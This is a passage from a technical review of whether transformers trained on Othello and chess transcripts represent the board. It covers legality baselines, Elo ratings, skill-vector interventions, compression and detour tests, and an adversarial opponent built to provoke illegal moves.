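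The 95% average on random games is good evidence that the championship model learned more than the habits of strong players. That average doesn't show that the model represents positions consistently, and tests by Vafa and colleagues suggest that it doesn't.

### What simple rules would score

The only legality baseline Li and colleagues report is the untrained network, whose top prediction is legal 6.7% of the time. This baseline is very easy to beat, since an untrained network has not even learned to avoid occupied squares. A simple rule that uses only part of the board would be a more useful baseline.

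One such rule is to play on any empty square next to an opposing disc. Nobody seems to have published its score over complete games, but the first few positions are easy to work out by hand. At the start, ten empty squares touch a white disc and four of them are legal for Black, so a random choice among the ten would be legal 40% of the time. After the moves C4 and C3, there are 13 such squares and still four legal moves, so the score falls to 31%.

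Even this rule requires the colours of the discs, which depend on all the flips so far. A rule that uses only the occupied squares is much closer to what the transcript gives directly. One such rule, playing on any empty square next to any disc, would be legal 33% of the time at the start (4 of 12 squares) and 25% after C4, C3 (4 of 16).

Simple rules predict legal moves better near the end of a game. About 99% of the random games last the full 60 moves, and before the last of those moves only one square is empty, so a model that just listed the unused squares would get that move right. An average over whole games therefore includes positions in which the colours of the discs hardly affect which moves are legal.

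Even in the opening, one line of discs can be enough to find a legal move. For example, after C4, C3, Black can play E6 because E5 is white and E4 is black, as they were at the start.

Cao and colleagues' classification of illegal moves helps to show what a simple rule would miss. They sort the moves by how much of the board a player must work out to avoid them:

- The square is already occupied.
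- The square is empty, but a disc there would not enclose any opposing discs.
- The move would be legal if it were the other player's turn.

A list of past moves is enough to avoid occupied squares, but avoiding the other errors requires knowing the colours along several lines and whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues scanned positions between moves 14 and 26 and found that all three kinds of error were possible in 97.8% of them. A model that tracked only which squares were full would have many chances to make an illegal move and would be very unlikely to produce hundreds of complete legal games by sampling. The random-game results are therefore much stronger evidence of some colour tracking than the top-1 score alone.

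The chess test is more exposed to shortcuts because the researcher supplies the starting square. A model could move the piece back to where it last came from, which only requires finding the last move that ended on the given square. In the earlier example, a knight had moved from g1 to f3, and f3g1 is a legal reply to the prompt f3. This shortcut fails if another piece now stands on the old square or blocks the way, or if the move would expose the king.

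Toshniwal and colleagues did not report a score for a rule of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the 97.7% such a rule could explain. Their best-trained small model did more than retreat, since it matched the player's actual destination 52% of the time. But a high legality score in this test would be more convincing if it were reported with the retreat rule's score on the same 1,000 positions.

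## Playing strength as evidence

Most legal moves are bad, so winning is harder than playing legally. In the chess game e2e4 e7e5 d1h5 b8c6 f1c4, for example, Black has 28 legal replies, and 20 of them let White give checkmate on the next move with h5f7. The queen captures a pawn beside Black's king, and the bishop on c4 protects the queen. To avoid this, Black has to consider where the queen and bishop stand, whether anything blocks their paths to f7, and which black pieces could defend that square. A model that had one of these pieces in the wrong place would still find a legal move easily, but it would probably lose.

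To win regularly, a player has to handle many such positions in a row, so luck and local rules of thumb explain less of a model's wins than of its legal moves. They can still explain some wins. For example, recapturing on the square where the opponent has just captured is often good, and a model can do it knowing little more than the last move and a piece that can reach the square. Black's problem above is also a well-known beginners' trap, so a network trained on millions of amateur games could have memorized the usual answer, g7g6.

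### From scores to ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 1400 should therefore score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, against a player rated 1300. The formula also works backwards, so researchers can estimate a model's rating from its score against an opponent whose rating they know. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, which means that a rating is informative only within one pool of opponents.

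### A chess model trained on 16 million games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both process games in standard chess notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) and spell out each move one character at a time. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger model 99.8%.

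The models played Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program, at level 0, its weakest setting. Karvonen estimates its rating at this level at about 1300 Elo. The smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%, which correspond to ratings of roughly 1270 and 1400 under the Elo formula. In another 5,000 games per model, the scores were 49.6% and 69.6%. Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently in those games, which may explain the higher scores.

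In a random sample of 100 of the models' games, each game differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the models did not get these results by replaying whole games. However, as with the Othello games whose opening was missing from training, a new sequence of moves can still lead to a familiar kind of position.

### The drop after random openings

Karvonen also started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the models did much worse. By the Elo formula, the larger model lost about 420 rating points and the smaller about 290.

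| Score against Stockfish level 0 | 25 million parameters | 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 49.6% | 69.6% |
| Normal start, skill vector added | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| Normal start, skill vector subtracted | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Random start | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Random start, skill vector added | 31.3% | 43.2% |

In Karvonen's follow-up test, Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from normal starts and after 20 random moves. This gives no sign that random openings push every result towards 50%, whoever is playing, as a reader of Karvonen's post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* had suggested they might. Such an effect also could not take a score from 70% down to 17%, because it would not push results below 50%.

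One possible cause is that the models stop tracking the board accurately. Random moves produce arrangements of pieces that human games rarely reach, and rules of thumb learned from human games may fail there. The legality results give this explanation some support. Balogh and Jelasity's models made more errors after random openings, and the accuracy of Toshniwal and colleagues' model fell as random games got longer.

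Karvonen favours another explanation, that the models are imitating weak players. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between two very weak players, so the best prediction is another bad move, even if the model represents the board accurately.

To test this, he trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. On ordinary games it was right about 90% of the time. On 4,000 games with random starts, it classified 99.4% as low-skill. The 99.4% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe could choose only between two answers and had been trained on turns 25 to 35 of ordinary games.

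The skill vector gives better evidence. Karvonen averaged a model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this vector to the activations during play should push the model towards imitating strong players. It raised the larger model's score by 2.7 percentage points from normal starts and by 26.5 points after random openings. We would expect the larger gain after random openings if they had been suppressing skill that the model still had. This explanation also fits the comparison between the two models, which differ by about 150 rating points from normal starts, scored almost the same after random openings, and separated again once he added the vector.

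A low score is weak evidence about how well a model represents the board. With the vector subtracted, the larger model scored 11.9% from normal starts, below its score after random openings. But Karvonen kept only settings at which the models still made over 98% legal moves, so a model can play this badly while seldom breaking the rules.

But the vector restored only about half of the lost strength, in both percentage points and Elo. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that he can't tell whether the rest reflects a failure to generalise or the crudeness of the intervention. So imitation of weak players probably explains much of the drop, and an unreliable representation of the board could explain the rest.

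Counting illegal moves in the random-start games would help to separate the two causes, since losing track of the board leads to illegal moves as well as the bad legal ones that come from imitating a weak player. The 98% floor is too loose for this purpose because it allows one illegal move in every 50, ten times the larger model's usual rate.

Karvonen got more direct evidence that the model uses a representation of the board by editing its activations, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. In 5,000 positions, he erased a piece the model was about to move from its activations, but left the transcript unchanged. The share of the larger model's sampled moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. A win rate alone could not have shown that the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

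### Playing better than the players in the training games

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained to predict human moves can play better than the people it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess transcripts, limiting each model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

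The result depended on the sampling temperature τ, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the model samples from its predicted probabilities, and as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At τ = 0.001, the models limited to 1000-rated and 1300-rated players both reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, a 1500 player should score about 95% against a 1000 player. The model limited to 1500-rated players did not exceed 1500.

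Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the good move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, with each player making a different one. A model that has learned their average assigns a probability of 40% to the good move and 20% to each blunder. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it is no better than the players. At τ = 0.5 it plays the good move 57% of the time, and near τ = 0 it almost always does.

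They also prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at τ = 1, provided every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The imitator's average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. A low temperature helps only if the players' mistakes differ, because it favors their most common move and so can't remove a blunder that most of them share. This may be why the 1500 model did not improve on its players. In positions common enough to measure, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the other two sets.

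For the 1000-limited model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, as one would expect if the lower temperature helps mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

So averaging can explain how a model surpasses its teachers without calculating ahead or discovering anything new, which is all that Zhang and colleagues claim. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later distinguished this "skill denoising" from two other ways a model might surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. The extra 500 points are therefore no special evidence of a board model, and count for about as much as 1500-level play by any other transcript model.

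Averaging doesn't explain how the model combines people's choices. From about move 16 until the endgame, most positions occur only once in the training data, so there is a single recorded move and nothing to average. The model has to combine moves that people made in different but similar positions, which requires some way of identifying similar positions. The obvious basis is where the pieces stand, though coarser information, such as which side has more pieces and whether a king is exposed, might be enough for part of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations of the model's last layer and found that games were grouped partly by who was winning, which fits either possibility.

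### Models that are given the board

The best-known strong chess transformer has no need to track the board at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, gave their networks each position as a FEN, a one-line description of the board. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the FEN is

r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4

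The slashes separate the eight rows, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. The fields after the rows give the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. The last row, RNBQKB1R, shows that White has a bishop on f1 and nothing on g1. A model that receives the transcript instead must infer both facts from the moves.

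Ruoss and colleagues took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained networks to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value, without searching through possible replies.

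The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorised positions can't account for that score.

Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was 2299. Under the Elo formula, the gap between this rating and its rating against people would mean that the network should score 97% against itself. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the two groups of opponents have poorly matched ratings, people resign lost games that programs play out, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Ratings from different studies, with different opponents, are at least as hard to compare.

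These results are strong evidence that a transformer can learn to evaluate a board it is given, but not that it can work out the board from a list of moves, because this network was always given the board. The gap of many hundreds of points between this network and Karvonen's also doesn't show that tracking the board is what holds transcript models back, because the two networks were trained differently as well. Training alone can make a large difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network on Stockfish's values for every move and another only to copy Stockfish's best move, both from the same million games, and the copying network was about 490 points weaker.

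One of their side experiments is relevant to Karvonen's random openings. Their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The FEN gave the network the location of every piece, so it could not have lost track of the board. Unfamiliar positions can evidently lower a model's rating by about 500 points just by making it evaluate moves less accurately. This may also explain the part of the drop that Karvonen's skill vector did not reverse, although shuffled pieces and random opening moves are unfamiliar in different ways.

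### Stronger players since 2024

The strongest recent transformers also receive the board as input. BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and its input has one entry for each of the 64 squares. *Chessformer* (2026) gives the networks it trains for playing strength the current position and the seven before it. *Amadeus* (2026) uses the same eight positions and adds both players' ratings. The earlier positions show the recent moves, but the networks don't have to reconstruct the current position from them.

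Small networks that learn from transcripts alone are far weaker. The best ones by Karvonen and by Zhang and colleagues have chess ratings of roughly 1400 to 1500. The general-purpose language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays better than that when given transcripts, but its training data covered much more than chess.

Hybrid systems add a search program to a network, as *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) does with its model Allie. The search program tries out moves on an exact board that ordinary software keeps up to date. A hybrid's rating therefore measures the network and the software together, so it is weaker evidence of what the network could track by itself.

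### What makes strength look like better evidence than it is

Researchers usually give their models some help, and the kind of help affects what a rating can show about the board.

| Model | Input | Approximate rating | Help during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 50 million parameters | Transcript | 1400 | Stockfish decides games that reach 90 turns |
| Zhang and colleagues, players up to 1000 | Transcript | 1500 | Five attempts at each move |
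| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | FEN | 2895 against people, 2299 against programs | Only legal moves considered; Stockfish helps to finish won games |

Memorized openings help most models. Karvonen's check allows up to ten turns of familiar moves, enough to reach a sound position from memory alone. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in their ordinary test games also occurred in training, mostly positions from very early in the game. Starting from random moves removes this advantage but may lead the model to imitate bad players. A fairer test would start from unusual openings that competent people have played.

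Weak opponents lower the standard, because an opponent that regularly gives away pieces can lose to a player that takes advantage only some of the time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives a rating of 3652 for Stockfish at full strength in April 2026, more than 2,000 points above the level-0 setting that Karvonen used. The choice of opponent can also favour a particular model. Karvonen trained another network on games played by Stockfish, and it was 100 to 200 points stronger in his tests, but he cautioned that those tests were also games against Stockfish.

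Karvonen stopped games at 90 turns and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish rated more than about a pawn ahead, so the model never had to convert such an advantage into checkmate. Ending games early also leaves out the positions with the longest histories, where a transcript model's tracking errors have had the most time to build up.

Retries can hide illegal moves. In Zhang and colleagues' games, a model lost for making illegal moves only if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being illegal, all five fail once in 100,000 turns, so even a model that often proposes illegal moves would rarely lose because of them. Retries matter much less at a temperature of 0.001, where the models surpassed the players whose games they were trained on, because a model at that temperature nearly always repeats the same move. The documentation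 for *chessLLM*, a hobbyist transcript model with 94 million parameters, also says to expect retries, and adds that illegal moves become more frequent as games get longer or more unusual.

A filter that admits only legal moves keeps illegal choices out of the results, so strong play with the filter is compatible with having learned nothing about which moves are legal. Ruoss and colleagues tested their value-predicting network without the filter. When it could choose among all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, its choice was legal in 0.5% of ordinary test positions and 10.5% of puzzles. Stockfish had rated only legal moves, so training never adjusted the network's values for illegal ones, and some of those values came out higher than the value of the best legal move. The low rates are therefore not a sign that the network misread the board. A network trained to copy Stockfish's best move, by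 contrast, chose a legal move in at least 99.5% of positions.

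## Tests with different move orders and forced detours

If a model tracks the board, it should make the same predictions in a given position regardless of the order of moves that led to it. Legality scores and ratings don't test this directly because they depend only on the one move the model plays each turn. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested for this in the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random games.

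### Comparing pairs of histories

The Othello move sequences C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 lead to the same board, on which White can play only C5 or E3. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after either sequence, and the compression test checks whether it does.

1. The researchers simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that two of them reached by different moves.
2. They give the model the first history and sample 30 continuations to the end of the game, using only moves to which the model gives a probability above 0.01.
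3. They give the model the second history, followed by each of the 30 continuations, and check whether every move still has a probability above 0.01.
4. The pair scores 0 if a single move fails this check, and 1 otherwise.

Compression precision is the average score over 1,000 samples. Random games diverge quickly, so nearly all the shared boards must come from openings, even though the continuations run to the end of the game.

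The scoring does not use the rules of Othello. A model that accepted every move after every history would score 1.00, so the researchers also need to test whether the model distinguishes between different boards.

The distinction test samples two different boards reached after the same number of moves. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, some continuation must be legal from one board and not from the other. For example, Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5 after C4, C3, and F2, F3, F4, F5 or F6 after C4, E3. F5 is legal on both boards, so it does not distinguish them. C2, D3 and E6 are legal only on the first, so the model should accept them after C4, C3 and reject them after C4, E3.

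Distinction recall is the share of truly separating sequences that the model treats in this way:

recall = |boundary(q1, q2) ∩ (Lm(s1) \ Lm(s2))| / |boundary(q1, q2)|.

Distinction precision is the share of sequences that separate s1 from s2 according to the model and are in fact legal from q1 and illegal from q2, out of all the sequences that separate them according to the model. Both boundaries are too large to list, so the researchers estimate the true boundary from 30 random legal continuations and the model's boundary from 30 continuations the model generates.

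| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game model does almost perfectly on these tests. This is stronger evidence than its top-1 score because the tests cover all the moves the model accepts, over continuations of about 50 moves. The result makes it much less likely that the model relies on rules of thumb that depend on move order, at least for histories that start from ordinary openings. But a network that worked out only the legal moves at each step would also pass.

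The championship model's 0.00 is harder to interpret because the scoring is too strict to show that the model treats two routes to the same board as unrelated. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves give about 1,500 chances to fail. If the model's legality predictions after the two histories differed independently on only one move in 200, it would still pass fewer than one pair in 1,000. The championship model predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, yet the untrained network also scores 0.00, so the test can't detect whatever the championship model has learned.

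### What the threshold penalises

A model that imitates strong players gives bad legal moves almost no probability, however well it tracks the board, and this lowers its score on the distinction test. For example, if the model gave C2 a probability below 0.01 after C4, C3, it would fail to separate the two boards by that move. A model that ignored half of all legal moves would recognise at most about half of the one-move separating sequences and a quarter of the two-move ones. The championship model's recall could therefore be as low as 0.27 largely because it ignores bad moves.

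The compression test has a related problem, which also affects good moves. The board after C4, C3, D3 is symmetric about a diagonal, so White's two legal moves, C5 and E3, are equally good. But players might habitually answer C4, C3, D3 with C5, and answer the mirror-image history D3, C3, C4, which reaches the same board, with E3. The best possible predictor of their games would then give C5 a high probability after the first history and perhaps 0.5% after the second. It would fail the compression test even though it represented the colour of every disc correctly, because the move order helps predict what people will do next. In random games, the ideal prediction depends only on the position.

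These problems support Balogh and Jelasity's objection to using a threshold. Lowering it would admit more bad legal moves, but also more illegal ones. Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold for models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. When they lowered it from 0.1 to 0.000001, the compression precision of a model trained on random routes rose from 0.16 to 0.99, while its distinction recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11. They concluded that none of the taxi models had recovered the map at any threshold. They report no such check for Othello.

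A second objection is that the test boards all came from simulated random games, while the championship model learned only from games by strong players. Some of the boards would be new to it, and many of the pairs sampled after three or four random moves probably involve openings that no expert would play. The random-game model was tested on the kind of position it was trained on, and it had also trained on far more games.

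### Forcing the model off its own path

In the detour test, which doesn't need a threshold, the model plays a game by greedy decoding. Before each move, there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace the model's choice with another legal move. In a random detour the replacement is random, and in an adversarial detour it is the legal move the model ranks lowest. A game counts as valid only if it contains no illegal move.

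| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship model, random detours | Championship model, adversarial detours | Random-game model, random detours | Random-game model, adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The published standard errors imply about 100 games per setting, so small differences, such as 0.66 against 0.70, mean nothing.

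At a 1% chance per move, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour, since 0.99^60 ≈ 0.55. If all of those games stayed valid, as games did when no detours were forced, the remaining 11 percentage points of valid games must come from the 45% of games with at least one detour, which means only about a quarter of those were valid. So a single unexpected move was usually enough to make the championship model break a rule later in the game.

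Vafa and colleagues write that this model "fails immediately", which overstates how often it makes an illegal move. With random detours at 10%, the model chooses about 54 of the 60 moves itself, so a 5% share of valid games corresponds to an error rate of about 5.4% per move (0.946^54 ≈ 0.05). That is close to the same model's 5.17% error rate on held-out championship games. The decline looks much steeper when a single illegal move makes the whole game count as invalid.

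### Why the championship model is perfect without detours

The model's perfect record without detours looks inconsistent with its held-out error rate of 5.17%. At that rate, the chance of 60 legal predictions in a row would be about 4% if errors were independent. The discrepancy is probably due to who chooses the moves.

In the held-out test, the model predicts every move of a game between two people. The players may make a move to which the model gave a low probability, and the model must then predict from the resulting position. A real game therefore contains many mild detours. When the model plays both sides greedily, it always plays the move it gives the highest probability, so the game stays on the lines it learned best.

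The 1.00 may also come from very few games. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so each starting point always leads to the same game. The paper doesn't say how the Othello games began. Li and colleagues' vocabulary has no start-of-game token, so the researchers must have supplied at least one move. If they supplied only one of the four possible first moves, the 0% row covers at most four different games per model. Longer openings taken from real games would have produced more variety, but a perfect score would then be harder to reconcile with the held-out error rate.

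### Which objection the detours answer

After a bad but legal move, the model can predict a strong player's reply and give other bad moves low probability, and it still passes the detour test as long as its top-ranked move is legal. The championship model often failed this test, so its inconsistency isn't just an effect of the threshold the researchers chose for separating accepted moves from rejected ones.

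The objection about unfamiliar boards remains, because random moves, and even more so the moves a model ranks lowest, lead to positions that strong players avoid. (Balogh and Jelasity later used lowest-probability moves to attack chess models.) The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has no reliable way to compute the board from one whose computation works in ordinary positions but fails in unfamiliar ones. Detours to moves that experts often choose, such as the second most popular reply, would help separate the two, because the model would no longer choose every move but the positions would stay familiar.

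Unfamiliarity may also matter less than it seems, since the same championship model did about as well on Rohekar and colleagues' random games as on championship games. If unfamiliar boards explained all the errors, its accuracy should have dropped more on the random games. A simpler explanation is that the model makes errors at a modest rate almost everywhere except on the move sequences it is most likely to produce. Either an imperfect board model or a large collection of rules of thumb could lead to this pattern.

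Detours barely test the random-game model on anything new, because games with random replacements resemble its training games. At an error rate of 0.01% per move, at least 99.4% of games should be valid. The average across the eight settings with detours was about 98%. This small shortfall may mean that a mixture of greedy choices and forced moves is slightly harder for the model than purely random play. The taxi models showed the same contrast: 10% random detours cut valid routes from 99% to 8% for a model trained on shortest routes but had no effect on one trained on random routes.

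### Teaching trained networks new questions about the board

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues looked for the same two abilities in how trained networks extrapolate on new tasks. They trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. The 12-layer transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They then made 100 small datasets, each with 100 move histories labelled 0 or 1. They assigned the labels to boards at random, so two histories that led to the same board always had the same label. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, continuing its training on the new task, and recorded its answers for other histories.

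A board without a label has no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the answers to two histories matched across the 100 copies. The score for respecting state is high if histories that lead to the same board get the same answer. The score for distinguishing state is high if histories that lead to different boards often get different answers. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

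Most histories that reach the same Othello board contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by listing the squares used. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, and the shorter beginnings of those sequences. Different orders can flip different discs, so the same ten squares can hold different patterns of colour.

| Network | Respects state, no game training | Respects state, game-trained | Distinguishes state, no game training | Distinguishes state, game-trained |
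|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

(RNNs, LSTMs and the two Mamba networks read a sequence while updating an internal memory, instead of looking back over all its tokens as a transformer does.)

Training on games made four of the five networks better at giving the same answer for the same board, but it did not help the transformer. All five became worse at telling different boards apart.

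The researchers split pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal next moves, to find out which boards the networks merged. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The other networks showed the same pattern, with the largest gap for the RNN (0.521 and 0.798). This is the main evidence that the networks group positions by their legal next moves.

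In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the board. The predicted board often contained errors, but the legal moves on it still frequently matched those on the true board. An exact match is a demanding standard, since even Li and colleagues' best probe, which got 98.3% of squares right, made about one error per board.

The merging does not necessarily show ignorance of the board. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a sensible learner would expect them to have similar labels. A person who could see every disc might generalise in the same way from 100 examples. This would lower the score for distinguishing boards even if the model tracked them correctly. All the test histories also came from one small family of openings, which makes similar boards especially common.

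The scores also depend heavily on the amount of new data. Increasing the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500 raised the transformer's score for distinguishing boards from 0.363 to 0.853 and lowered its score for respecting state from 0.862 to 0.578. To learn to separate boards so much better from a few hundred extra examples, the network must have either kept the differences between boards or recomputed those differences from the moves during fine-tuning.

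Another of the study's experiments suggests that the networks represent more than which next moves are legal. The researchers fine-tuned them on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The game-trained transformer answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never trained on games. On whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Both questions depend on discs all over the board, including many that have no effect on the next move. The size of these improvements is evidence that learning to predict moves gave the transformer something useful for working out the colours of the discs. Vafa and colleagues emphasise a different result, that networks with better scores on the study's main test also tended to do better on these questions.

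## Games built to provoke an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity wrote a chess opponent that aims for positions a model handles badly, whereas forced detours only take the model into unusual ones. The opponent plays only legal moves and picks the ones that make an illegal reply most likely. None of the 24 models tested against it was sound, and models with almost identical legal-move accuracy failed at very different rates.

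### The models and their opponents

All 24 models have the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and use the same notation as Toshniwal and colleagues' models. They were trained on six datasets. Three contain random games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The other three contain curated games: 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The researchers removed all games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

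They trained four models on each dataset. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction. Another learned to spread its probability evenly over all the legal options at each step, which amounts to all-moves training. The other two learned in the same ways but also had to name the piece on every square. This extra task made almost no difference to soundness, so the figures that follow are for models without it.

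In the test games, the model always plays Black and chooses its moves by greedy decoding. Unless the opponent moves at random, both sides play deterministically, so each starting position leads to exactly one game. To get many different games, Balogh and Jelasity started from 1,000 different 10-move openings taken from the model's training data. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or predicts that the game is over when it isn't.

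The main opponent is called the illegal move oracle. After a history s, it considers every legal move a for White and plays the one with the highest value of

max over a' ∉ W(sa) of M(a'|sa),

which is the probability of the model's likeliest illegal reply to a.

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 d7d6, White's bishop pins Black's knight on c6 to the king, so the knight can't move. Suppose that if White castles, the model's most likely illegal reply is the capture c6d4, at 20%. If White instead captures a pawn with d4e5, suppose the model gives 45% to the illegal recapture c6e5 and 40% to the legal recapture d6e5. The oracle plays d4e5, and the model plays the illegal move c6e5 because it is the top prediction. If the model had given d6e5 50%, it would have played that legal move and the game would have continued.

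For comparison, the researchers used several simpler opponents. One plays random legal moves. Another plays whichever legal move the model itself thinks most probable, so the model in effect plays both sides. A third always plays the legal move the model ranks lowest, which is the adversarial detour of Vafa and colleagues applied at every White turn. (A fourth, which tries to make a probe misread the board, was usually weak as well.)

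### Similar accuracy, different resistance

The next-token model trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen random games, and the one trained on 16 million Lichess games did so 99.85% of the time on unseen Lichess games. Their attack success rates differed widely.

| How the opponent chose its moves | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million Lichess games |
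|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The model's own most probable legal move | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The legal move the model ranks lowest | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 39% |

The oracle was the strongest opponent against every model, usually by a wide margin. Playing the model's lowest-ranked move was no more effective than playing at random, and against these two models it was less effective. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that improbable moves are essentially random to the model. This fits the Othello results, where adversarial detours did about as much damage as random ones. A model that keeps making legal moves after its own least probable moves are played has therefore passed a weaker test than the word "adversarial" implies.

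The researchers also tried a variant of the oracle that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking only the largest. Its results show how accuracy and resistance vary across the six datasets.

| Training games | Legal moves, next-token training | Attack success, next-token training | Legal moves, all-moves training | Attack success, all-moves training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100.0% | 95.39% | 100.0% |
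| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 100.0% | 96.71% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

The model with the highest legal-move accuracy, 99.98%, failed in 95% of games, and one with 99.77% failed in 64%. Among models this accurate, legal-move accuracy does not predict how often a model fails against an opponent looking for its errors.

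More training data made the models more robust, even where the success rate hardly changed. When the next-token training set grew from 500,000 random games to 10 million, the original oracle's games went from lasting about 21 moves after the opening to about 52, and the share that ended in an illegal move fell from 84% to 45%. Dividing by the number of turns the model took gives an illegal move on roughly 8% of turns with the small dataset and 1.7% with the large one, about a fivefold drop. The error rate on held-out games fell by a factor of 26, from 3.66% to 0.14%. The extra games therefore reduced errors in typical play much more than errors that an opponent deliberately provokes.

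### False endings and long games

The headline contrast of 97% against 39% overstates how much more often the random-game model makes illegal moves, because a model also fails if it predicts too early the token that ends each training game. Against the oracle, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 50.2%.

For the Lichess model, the share of games with an illegal move can't exceed the 39% total. Balogh and Jelasity report that illegal moves account for most successful attacks, with only a few exceptions, and they don't list this attack on this model among them. So if only illegal moves count, the comparison is probably between about 45% and a figure from 20% to 39%. The true gap could be a little larger, because each game stops at the first failure, and some that stopped at a false ending might have led to an illegal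 move later.

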